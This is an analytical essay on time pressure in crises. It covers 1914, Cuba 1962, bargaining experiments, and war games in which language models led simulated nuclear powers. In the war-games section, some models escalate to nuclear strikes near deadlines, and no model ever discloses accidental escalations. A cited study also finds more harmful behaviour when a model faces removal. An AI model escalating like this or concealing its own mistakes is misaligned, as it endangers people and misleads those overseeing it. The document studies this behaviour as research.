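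Several governments then tried to get the deadline extended. Sass (2014), in *Austria-Hungary Rejects Serbia’s Response*, describes their efforts as uncoordinated and some of their messages as contradictory. Nobody in Berlin had expected Serbia to be able to accept the demands. Serbia replied on time and accepted almost all of them, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations anyway. A longer deadline might have helped the other powers coordinate, but it would not have satisfied Austria-Hungary.

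Offers of mediation came too late. Germany and Austria-Hungary ignored Britain's proposal for a conference, according to the Open University's chronology. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany did not read Serbia's reply until 28 July, three days after Serbia delivered it. He decided that it removed any reason for war and suggested that Austro-Hungarian troops occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and stop there while the powers negotiated. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day.

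By then the armies were also short of time. To mobilise, a country called up its reservists and sent them to the frontier by train, following timetables that staff officers had prepared years earlier. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its Schlieffen Plan relied on defeating France while the slower Russian army was still assembling, so each day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work.

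On 24 and 25 July Russia began military preparations short of mobilisation. It tried to keep them secret, but German intelligence noticed. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, warned that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable for us" (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, *New Light on 1914?*, 2017).

The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. At three the next morning he told Vienna to accept a negotiated solution. Russia ordered general mobilisation later that day. On 31 July Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, offered to support any reasonable German proposal and to stay out of the war if France and Russia rejected it. Berlin had probably heard about Russia's general mobilisation before Grey's telegram was drafted.

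Germany then gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising and France 18 hours to promise neutrality. By 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

The advantage of attacking may have been largely imaginary. Van Evera (1984) argues that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win short, decisive wars. In Fearon's example, this would mean leaders thought they were in the right-hand column when they were in the left. New weapons could easily cause the same mistake, since nobody knows how much a first strike with them would achieve until someone launches one.

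### Did the timetables cause the war?

*The Guns of August* (1962), by the historian Barbara Tuchman, is the best-known account of 1914 as a war that escaped its leaders' control. She wrote that heads of government tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

Marc Trachtenberg agrees that Russia's general mobilisation cut off negotiations that might have led to an agreement, but he objects that the leaders knew what they were risking. Russian ministers hid their early measures because they understood that Germany might respond, and they went ahead anyway.

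He also argues that the danger of war prompted the negotiations. Fearon's evidence supports him. On 18 July the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so it had little effect when Russia's foreign minister warned three days later that his country could not tolerate an attack on Serbia. Bethmann changed course only after Russia began to mobilise. A slower, quieter crisis might have left him convinced that the Russians were bluffing.

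Trachtenberg thinks Russia took military steps too quickly, Britain was too slow to act diplomatically, and Germany showed interest in a political solution only at the very end. In his view, the July 1914 crisis could easily have ended differently.

Dale Copeland, who replied to Trachtenberg in the same exchange, thinks more time would have achieved very little. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, takes a position between them. He calls Bethmann's policy a "calculated risk", in which the chancellor backed a local war and accepted the chance of a much larger one.

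A few more days at the end of July might have prevented the war if Trachtenberg is right, but would only have postponed it if Copeland is. Either way, governments wasted much of the time they had. Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement that would satisfy Austria-Hungary and still leave Serbia its sovereignty. Thirty-seven days passed between the assassination and Britain's entry into the war, so the shortage of time in the last week can't fully explain why they gave it so little thought.

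### The first day of the Cuban missile crisis

The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's interpretation mistaken but says it was quite valuable during the Cuban missile crisis. President John F. Kennedy had read her book and worried about stumbling into war in the same way.

On the morning of 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He secretly recorded his meetings with his advisers that day, so historians can compare their first reactions with what they did later.

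According to the transcript published by the JFK Library, Secretary of State Dean Rusk described two options at the morning meeting. The United States could attack without warning, or it could consult its allies and pressure the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Most of the discussion was about attacking. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara insisted that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted complete surprise. Kennedy worried that if he announced a strike in advance, the Soviets would threaten to fire the missiles.

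Towards the end of the meeting Kennedy listed his options as a strike on the missile sites, a wider air attack and an invasion. He said of the first, "We're certainly going to do number one".

The advisers met again that evening. In Naftali and Zelikow's transcript, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, intelligence officials estimated that the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks, and one of them much sooner. This was the kind of rapid shift in power that Powell considers dangerous. McNamara said the air force could strike on Saturday 20 October if Kennedy decided on Friday. He also raised the idea of a blockade against further weapons, combined with constant surveillance, but said it had "some major defects".

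Few of those present expected a warning to work. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, said an ultimatum would at least give Khrushchev a chance to respond in a way that made the strike unnecessary, but added that "you're not going to get that kind of response". Twelve days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

The eventual terms were just as hard to foresee. In the morning Kennedy had asked how many American weapons were in Turkey, and an adviser guessed about 15 missiles. Those missiles became part of the deal.

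If Kennedy had been forced to decide that day, he would probably have ordered an air strike. His own words are strong evidence for this, although he had also let his advisers keep working on a political approach. *Coercive Diplomacy*, however, quotes the recollection of Robert Kennedy, his brother and attorney general, that the president believed "from the start" that Khrushchev would change his position if given enough time and shown determination. That belief is hard to find in the recordings from the first day.

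### From air strike to blockade to deal

The extra days changed what Kennedy knew about the air strike. On the first day he preferred to hit only the missile sites, because a small attack would be easier to justify. The Joint Chiefs opposed this from the beginning because it would leave Soviet and Cuban aircraft free to retaliate, and on 19 October they agreed to recommend a massive attack without warning.

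By then many of the civilians favoured a blockade. It would show determination without killing anyone at the outset, and the United States could still attack later. The National Security Council (1962) met for two hours and 40 minutes on the afternoon of 20 October, the first day the planned strike could have taken place. Kennedy chose the blockade.

The next morning General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike, briefed Kennedy again. The State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* records that McNamara and Taylor could not promise to destroy every missile. Those present also agreed that a strike must include the airfields and that military action must lead to an invasion and occupation of Cuba. Sweeney wanted another 150 aircraft to attack the missiles and 500 for the whole operation, according to the State Department's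 *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. Five days earlier, Kennedy had thought he was "certainly" going to carry out a limited strike, but the strike under discussion was now larger and would be the first step of an invasion.

Even so, the Americans missed crucial facts about the Soviet force in Cuba. It had about 42,000 troops, several times the American estimate, and short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. McNamara learned about these warheads only decades later. Kennedy was partly lucky, because deliberation led him to avoid a danger he didn't fully know about.

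Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine". It gave Khrushchev time to reconsider, and ships carrying military cargo stopped or turned back before reaching the line. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey.

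Kennedy publicly accepted Khrushchev's first offer. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months, as long as Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that he had protected Cuba, and Kennedy did not have to defend a trade to Congress or NATO. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

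### What the delay cost

Supporters of an air strike had argued that a blockade would work too slowly, and they were right that the missiles would be ready first. By 28 October, American intelligence judged that all 24 launchers for the medium-range missiles were operational. If Khrushchev had refused to withdraw the missiles, Kennedy would have had to choose between accepting them and attacking a force that could fire back. That was the choice McNamara had most wanted to avoid on the first day of the crisis. McNamara thought the missiles made no difference to the strategic balance, but the Joint Chiefs disagreed.

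Keeping forces on alert also left more time for accidents. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* retells how a bear at a base in Minnesota set off intruder alarms across the region. An airfield in Wisconsin sounded the wrong alarm, one that signalled the start of a war, and an officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed fighters took off.

The most dangerous day was 27 October, when Soviet troops in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had already agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but he held back. The same day, American warships dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. Their crews didn't know it had a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the exhausted captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer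 on board, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to dissuade him. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing it.

Slow communication added to the danger. The Americans had told Moscow how they would signal submarines to surface, but the message apparently never reached B-59. Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy, and his tougher public demand arrived before Kennedy had answered the letter. Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on Moscow radio because the usual channels were too slow. The two governments set up a direct hotline in 1963. Faster communication would have left more time to think, so people who want slower decisions have good reason to support it.

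Kennedy put the chance of disaster at between one in three and even, according to Allison, in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Nobody can check that estimate, but it gives a sense of what waiting might have cost. Suppose the danger was spread evenly over the six days between Kennedy's announcement and the deal. A risk of about 6.5% a day would add up to one in three:

1 − (1 − 0.065)⁶ ≈ 0.33

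A risk of about 11% a day would add up to one half over six days. Another six days like those would have been just as dangerous.

The week before the announcement was much safer. Khrushchev did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, and American forces had not yet gone on high alert. Kennedy's change of mind about the air strike happened almost entirely in that week. He could think in private because nothing had yet forced him to respond, an advantage a government under attack does not have.

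### How deadlines affect bargaining

A deadline can help produce an agreement as well as prevent one. When Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin on 27 October, he warned that time was running out and asked for an answer by the next day, though he said this was a request and not an ultimatum. Khrushchev seems to have been ready to give way before Dobrynin's report arrived, so the warning probably hurried his announcement more than it changed his mind.

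People often settle at the last moment. In one sample of legal cases, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. Until then, each side can hope that the other will concede first. More opportunities to bargain can make agreement less likely. In one experiment, pairs with more chances to agree on how to share a sum of money made smaller concessions and failed to agree more often.

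*Bargaining, Deadlines, Private Information*, a theoretical study, finds that when failure would have worse consequences, negotiators reach more agreements, and a larger proportion of them right at the deadline. This resembles the end of the missile crisis, when failure could have meant nuclear war.

Emin Karagözoğlu and Martin Kocher tested the effect of deadline length in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*. Pairs of people had either ten minutes or 90 seconds to agree on how to divide some money. The shorter deadline hardly changed their first proposals, their concessions or the average settlement. But pairs with only 90 seconds were more likely to end without a deal and less likely to choose an equal split. The increase in failures was greatest among pairs whose first proposals were far apart.

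A deadline of about a day could work in 1962, when 48 hours did not in 1914, partly because the two sides had less left to settle. By 27 October, Kennedy and Khrushchev had exchanged several letters, and both were willing to trade the Soviet missiles in Cuba for an American promise not to invade. They mainly had to settle what to do about the American missiles in Turkey. In 1914, Serbia received a long list of demands it had not seen before from Austria-Hungary, which had made no effort to find terms Serbia could accept.

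The comparison has limits, because the laboratory negotiators were dividing small sums of money and neither side could gain by ending the talks early. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary wanted its deadline to pass without an agreement so that it could attack Serbia. Another week would have helped only if someone had used it to persuade Austria-Hungary not to attack.

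## War games with machines and deadlines

In a war game, people or computer programs play the leaders and officers in an invented crisis. Researchers can run the same crisis several times and change one condition, such as the time available for diplomacy, which historians can't do with a real crisis like July 1914. Games can also include weapons that no army has yet. A game could therefore test quite directly whether faster decisions make war more likely. Most published experiments tested something else, such as how officers respond to the loss of a drone or how aggressive a language model is, and readers can easily mistake their results for findings about speed.

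### RAND's game with autonomous weapons

RAND ran a war game for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The human players commanded forces equipped with AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict and chose how much autonomy to give those systems. The speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. The flash-war argument predicts this result, although people had chosen the settings.

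The players also used the settings to send messages. Giving the weapons more autonomy signalled resolve, presumably because the other side would then expect an attack to bring a response without further discussion. Like Russia's mobilisation in 1914, this also takes away time that both sides may need later.

Yuna Huh Wong, the report's lead author, and her colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. They also thought crewed systems might deter an attack better than uncrewed ones.

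RAND calls the report exploratory, and its findings on speed come from a single game. Without another game in which similar players had slower weapons, nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from speed and how much from the scenario or the players. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that a good game leads people to insights they hadn't thought of. This game showed that a commander might increase a weapon's autonomy as a signal, which planners could easily have overlooked.

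### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Crewed aircraft may deter better because a government is more likely to avenge a pilot than a machine. That reluctance to avenge machines can also keep a crisis small. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

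Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether having a crew aboard a downed aircraft affected how military planners responded. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise identical, and every team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

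| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a recovery mission | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Expressed a wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone suggested diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams still worried about looking weak, so losing a drone mattered politically.

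The split is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven teams. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, so if three would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that those three were the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from a list of five responses. On average they favoured milder retaliation for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

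Real incidents fit this pattern less neatly. The Forge, an Australian defence journal, reports that Israel shot down an Iranian drone in February 2018 and then bombed the Syrian air base it had come from. During the raid, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel widened its attacks until Russia intervened. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and used cyberattacks instead. Lin-Greenberg calls this restraint, while The Forge calls it escalation into a new domain. Both descriptions are fair, since a cyberattack is milder than an air strike but still an attack.

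Drones could also make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense because they make it politically easier for governments to use force, Lin-Greenberg said at an event described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. He found in another war game that people were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected no retaliation.

His experiments test the kind of aircraft rather than speed, since every team had the same half hour, and the drones were remotely piloted, not autonomous. But this kind of restraint depends on people having time to choose it. Trump could call off the 2019 strike because some time passed between the order and the attack. If software had fired back at the missile battery within a second, he would have had no time to act on his view that a drone was not worth a war.

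### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Officers have little time for experiments, so researchers increasingly use language models as players in war games. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations and found that the models escalated unpredictably, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Those models are now old, and later studies have tested newer ones in much more complicated crises.

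Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers. One had better technology and more warheads, the other a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games. A turn worked like this:

1. Each model assessed the crisis and how far it could trust its opponent's announcements.
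2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do, which could be different.
4. The simulation revealed both choices at once. The side with the more severe action generally gained territory, and a bigger gap brought a bigger gain.

The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a severity score, which the models couldn't see. Complete surrender scored −95, a limited nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000. A side that got five points ahead in territory won immediately. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that took the action knew when this was an accident.

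Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won. The wins reported below exclude games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average severity without | Average severity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
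| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive under a deadline. The other two models were about as aggressive with a deadline as without one, and Claude's results got worse mainly because GPT-5.2 had changed. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. In one of those losses, Claude was nearly four points ahead on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

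Payne found a striking change in one model, which doesn't show that deadlines make language models in general more warlike. The result is still a useful warning for testers, because anyone who had seen only the games without deadlines would have described GPT-5.2 as too cautious.

### How much the deadline explains

GPT-5.2's change in behavior under deadlines is unlikely to be luck. It chose an action at least as severe as a limited nuclear strike in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of six without one, counting both sides of its game against itself. Such actions include threats against cities, which Payne's scale ranks above small nuclear strikes. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

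A bigger problem is that Payne used different stories in the games with deadlines. In the games without deadlines, the models faced a test of their alliances or a challenge from a rising power. In the games with deadlines, Payne told some models that their government faced destruction, or that the enemy was about to launch and the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation". Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

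Some of Payne's evidence does suggest that the deadline contributed to escalation. In one scenario with a time limit, a race for mineral rights in which nobody's survival was at stake, GPT-5.2 still went at least as far as a limited nuclear strike in both of its games. In one of them, it was behind on turn 15, the last, and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It chose a nuclear strike and won. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline.

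The three full-scale nuclear wars fit a deadline effect less well. Two happened by turn 5 of the first-strike story, with ten turns left. Gemini chose one deliberately on turn 4. In the other, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, which the accident rule turned into a war. Fear of an enemy attack explains these two better than a shortage of turns, as Fearon's reasoning about the advantage of striking first would suggest. The third came on turn 19 of 20, when GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of smaller nuclear strikes and an accident again made it a full-scale war.

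A time limit may also matter mostly because of what happens when it runs out. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tested a harder target with and without a penalty for missing it, in a simulation unrelated to war. The harder target alone raised the paper's measure of harmful behaviour by an average of 9.3 percentage points across three models. When a model that missed the target would also be removed from the simulation, the rise was 29.3 points. Payne's deadlines similarly combined a time limit with a final defeat. A deadline after which talks continue might have much less effect.

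### A game that could not end in a deal

Eight of the 30 actions available in Payne's war games were concessions, from small gestures to surrender. No model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model chose was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of all choices.

Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for the models than escalation, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. His scoring could be a simpler explanation, because a side that chose the milder action usually lost territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. A model could propose a ceasefire, but no agreement could end the game with both sides better off, so the models couldn't make a trade like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis. The games therefore can't show whether a deadline prevents a settlement that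 more time would have produced.

The game also ended at its deadline, whereas most real crises continue after theirs, even when the deadline is an ultimatum. A model that used nuclear weapons on the last turn won if it then held more territory. It never had to govern the country afterwards or live with the retaliation and the deaths, as real leaders would.

Payne also counted his deadlines in turns rather than minutes. A model made the same assessment and forecast on each turn, whether it had two turns left or thirty. By contrast, the bargaining experiment described earlier limited people's time by the clock, and the Patriot crew had only a minute. Payne tested what happens when a player runs out of opportunities to act, so his results don't show how well anyone thinks in a hurry.

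The accidents in his games show more about the value of time. At least one occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The model responsible could have told its opponent about the accident in its next public statement, and the instructions prompted it to consider doing so, but no model ever did. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate attacks. A pause between moves helps correct a mistake only if somebody uses it to explain, and the models may have kept quiet because looking dangerous helped them win.

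### Newer models and human players

Later studies have found that the wording of a crisis can greatly affect how much models escalate, even when the deadline stays the same. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions primed them to think in terms of coercion. Framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation.

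Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied only the language of the instructions. Nine models read an account of the first nine rounds of a worsening dispute over an invented resource, then chose what to do in the tenth and final round. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and using them won the game with no chance of retaliation. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The final round was the same in both languages, so the deadline can't explain the difference. The rules also gave the models an unusually strong reason to launch, so the number of strikes is weak evidence of what they would recommend against an enemy able to hit back.

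According to research cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a model can make a different decision when given the same prompt again. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) watched AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. They concluded that nobody knows what causes the escalation and that researchers should find out.

Comparisons of AI models with human players have given conflicting results. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 107 national security experts and several teams simulated by AI models the same crisis in the Taiwan Strait, in which an AI weapon, which could fire automatically, misfired. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered their choices. But in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), another exercise about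 Taiwan, the human team kept escalating and signalling that it would confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), six models and a group of human participants all chose more severe actions in the second round of a crisis than in the first. Severity rose most for Gemini and Claude, stayed comparatively stable for ChatGPT, and rose moderately for the human participants. Some of that increase may be a reasonable response to a worsening crisis.

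A government therefore can't assume that replacing people with a language model will make its decisions more or less aggressive. The effect depends on the model, the people and the instructions. These comparisons are also between different decision-makers, and none shows what happens when the same one has less time.

These war games bear more on decision-support systems than on autonomous weapons, because the software that guides a Ukrainian drone does not reason about deterrence. Language models are more likely to influence a war through systems used at headquarters, such as Maven. A model that becomes much more aggressive near a deadline could give a commander worse advice when the commander has the least time to question it.

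### What a real test of speed would need

None of these experiments compared similar players in the same crisis who differed only in how fast their weapons were or how long they had to decide. Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly give half their teams three minutes to respond to a reported attack and the other half 30 minutes. The report would be false, and a correction would arrive after ten minutes. The rules would have to allow a settlement, and the researchers would count how many teams fired, how many contacted the other side and how many settled.

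Researchers could then run the game again with software making the first response. If teams given 30 minutes fired less often but teams supervising fast software did not, handing over the decision would be the problem. If teams given three minutes fired as often as the software, lack of time would be the more likely cause.

This would need many more players than most war games have. Suppose 60% of hurried teams and 30% of unhurried ones would fire. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of evidence, researchers would need roughly this many teams in each group:

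7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

That makes 78 teams, or about 310 people in teams of four. Lin-Greenberg had 28. Detecting a smaller difference would take more teams, so a game with only a handful could easily miss a real effect of speed.

Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but running one model a thousand times is more like asking one officer a thousand times than asking a thousand officers. An article in War on the Rocks argues that war games produce human data, because players bring professional knowledge and attitudes to risk that their careers have shaped. Models might still help researchers find faults in a scenario before taking up 300 officers' time.

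Lin-Greenberg warns that the low stakes of a war game may lead players to take more risks than they would in a real crisis, although he thinks experts generally take these exercises seriously. If players do take more risks, both the hurried and the unhurried teams would probably fire too often, so the difference between the two groups would be a better guide to the effect of speed than the number of shots in either.

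## Proposals to keep time for human decisions

Nobody has yet tested experimentally how much difference extra time makes in a crisis, but governments still have to set rules for their weapons. A country could adopt some proposals alone because they restrict only its own machines, while others require an agreement with a rival that might cheat.

### Limits on time, area and targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants strict limits on how long, where and against what an autonomous weapon may act. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require that people can supervise them and switch them off in time (ICRC, 2026). Diplomats in the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems put similar limits into a December 2025 draft, which also covers how many attacks a weapon may make by itself (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling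 text*, 2025).

Such limits shorten the time a fault can continue before a person is involved again, though they don't slow down any single shot. Suppose a loitering munition searches a strip one kilometre wide at 150 kilometres an hour. Civilian lorries that its software would mistake for missile launchers are scattered at random across the area, with an average of one per 100 square kilometres.

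| Time limit | Area searched (km²) | Such lorries in that area, on average | Chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 375 | 3.75 | 98% |
| 1 hour | 150 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 20 minutes | 50 | 0.5 | 39% |

The shorter search would also find fewer real launchers. A commander who knows roughly where they are can avoid much of that shortfall by drawing the boundary around them. Boundaries can also keep weapons away from targets whose loss would alarm a nuclear power, such as the Russian radars in Laird's Kaliningrad scenario.

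A cap on attacks has to cover the whole force. If each of 500 drones may attack twice before a person checks the results, a fault they all share could still cause 1,000 wrong attacks. The cap must also be able to stop the weapons from firing, unlike Knight Capital's $2 million limit, which was not connected to the software that sent the orders.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers but is back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine might attack someone who is wounded or surrendering.

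That ban would be a significant handicap for an army whose enemy advances on foot. The army could still use most of today's guided drones, because a pilot picks their targets.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to finish an attack within the intended time and area, or to stop or ask for instructions if it can't, so at least one large military considers such limits workable. A rival can sometimes see where a weapon flies, but can't see what its software would do at the edge of that area.

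### When a weapon loses contact

A convention signed at The Hague in 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. An army can check whether its mines meet this reliability standard by testing a sample.

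For a drone, the equivalent might be flying home when it loses its radio link. A boat could stop, and a missile could crash in an empty area. But a gun that protects a ship from missiles can't safely switch itself off.

The main objection to making drones turn back when they lose their link is that an enemy with a jammer could turn back every drone. Ukraine's drone makers developed terminal guidance so that drones could continue without the link. Suppose jamming breaks the link on 60 of 100 flights, and on 45 of those the pilot has already chosen a target. If drones always turned back, 60 attacks would be lost. If they turned back only when nobody had chosen a target, 15 would be lost, and a person would still have chosen every target. However, nobody could call off the other 45 attacks in their last few seconds.

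On a peacetime patrol, the stricter rule does little harm beyond wasting a flight. An opponent could still clear an area of patrols by jamming them, but the jamming would be a warning that something was wrong.

### Interception without retaliation

Another proposal lets software shoot down incoming missiles but requires a person to order any attack on whoever fired them. In the earlier example of two fleets of uncrewed boats, North's software mistook sunlight for a launch, and the two sides launched 126 missiles within six seconds. Suppose South's software could only intercept, firing one interceptor for each missile. If North's software could tell interceptors from attacking missiles, the two sides would make four launches in all. If it mistook the interceptors for an attack and kept firing two missiles for each, the two sides would make 28 launches by the sixth second, but none of South's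 would be aimed at a boat.

South would pay for this restraint in a real surprise attack. If North fired one missile at each of South's 20 boats, and each missile that got through sank its target, the number left to fight back would be:

boats left = 20 × share of missiles intercepted

South would have 18 boats left if it intercepted 90% of the incoming weapons, ten if it intercepted 50%, and none if it had no working defence. In that last case, its government would be tempted to let the software fire back. Keeping some boats out of range would reduce that temptation, much as submarines give a president more time to think about nuclear retaliation.

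The rule wouldn't prevent every tragedy. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 thought they were intercepting a missile. Compliance is also hard to check from outside because, for example, the vertical launch cells on American destroyers can hold either interceptors or Tomahawk cruise missiles.

### Pauses and distance

A military version of a trading halt could count a force's own launches and, above a certain number, stop further attacks until an officer had reviewed them. Unlike a stock exchange, a force can halt only itself, so its defences would have to stay on.

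An enemy could exploit the pause, though it would gain little from a short one. In one minute, a boat travelling at 40 knots gets about 1.2 kilometres closer, which cuts two seconds off the flight of a missile moving at 600 metres per second. In an hour, the boat could cover 74 kilometres and its side could bring up reinforcements. A minute may be enough for an officer to replay a recording and see that the alarm was caused by sunlight on a wave. The officer, not the software, would have to end the pause, because software that ended it on detecting a launch could be responding to another false alarm.

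Distance gives both sides time without either having to trust the other's software:

distance needed = missile speed × time wanted

| Time wanted | Missile at 600 m/s | Missile at 1,700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 12 km | 34 km |
| 1 minute | 36 km | 102 km |
| 5 minutes | 180 km | 510 km |

Radar can show whether boats keep their distance. At 40 knots, a boat that broke the agreement would need more than seven minutes to get from 12 kilometres away to three. But some straits are too narrow for boats to stay that far apart, and a country that withdraws from disputed waters may appear to give up its claim to them. Faster missiles also require distances that few navies would accept in peacetime.

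### What rivals have agreed before

In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline. It carried written messages, so each side could translate and think before replying. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft taking off were going to investigate.

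A hotline could help two governments avoid a war after an exchange that lasts six seconds, though it can't stop the exchange itself. It costs very little and doesn't weaken either side's forces, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

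The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet ships and aircraft behaved near each other. Warships from the two countries had been following each other so closely that some collided. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other. It set no fixed minimum distance. It did not limit weapons, so it needed no inspectors, and crews could see for themselves when another ship broke the rules. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss complaints.

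The agreement could prevent accidents, but not deliberate confrontations. In 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American warships that were sailing through Black Sea waters the Soviet Union claimed.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement for autonomous systems in which states would settle in advance how their uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet another country's forces. They also suggested marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of agreed areas.

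The 1972 agreement relied heavily on captains' judgment, but software needs more exact instructions. An opponent that knew those instructions could exploit them, for example by repeatedly sailing at a boat programmed to give way. States could reduce this risk by publishing only rules for peacetime encounters and keeping their combat rules secret. A boat that gives way too often would probably do less harm than one that opens fire by mistake.

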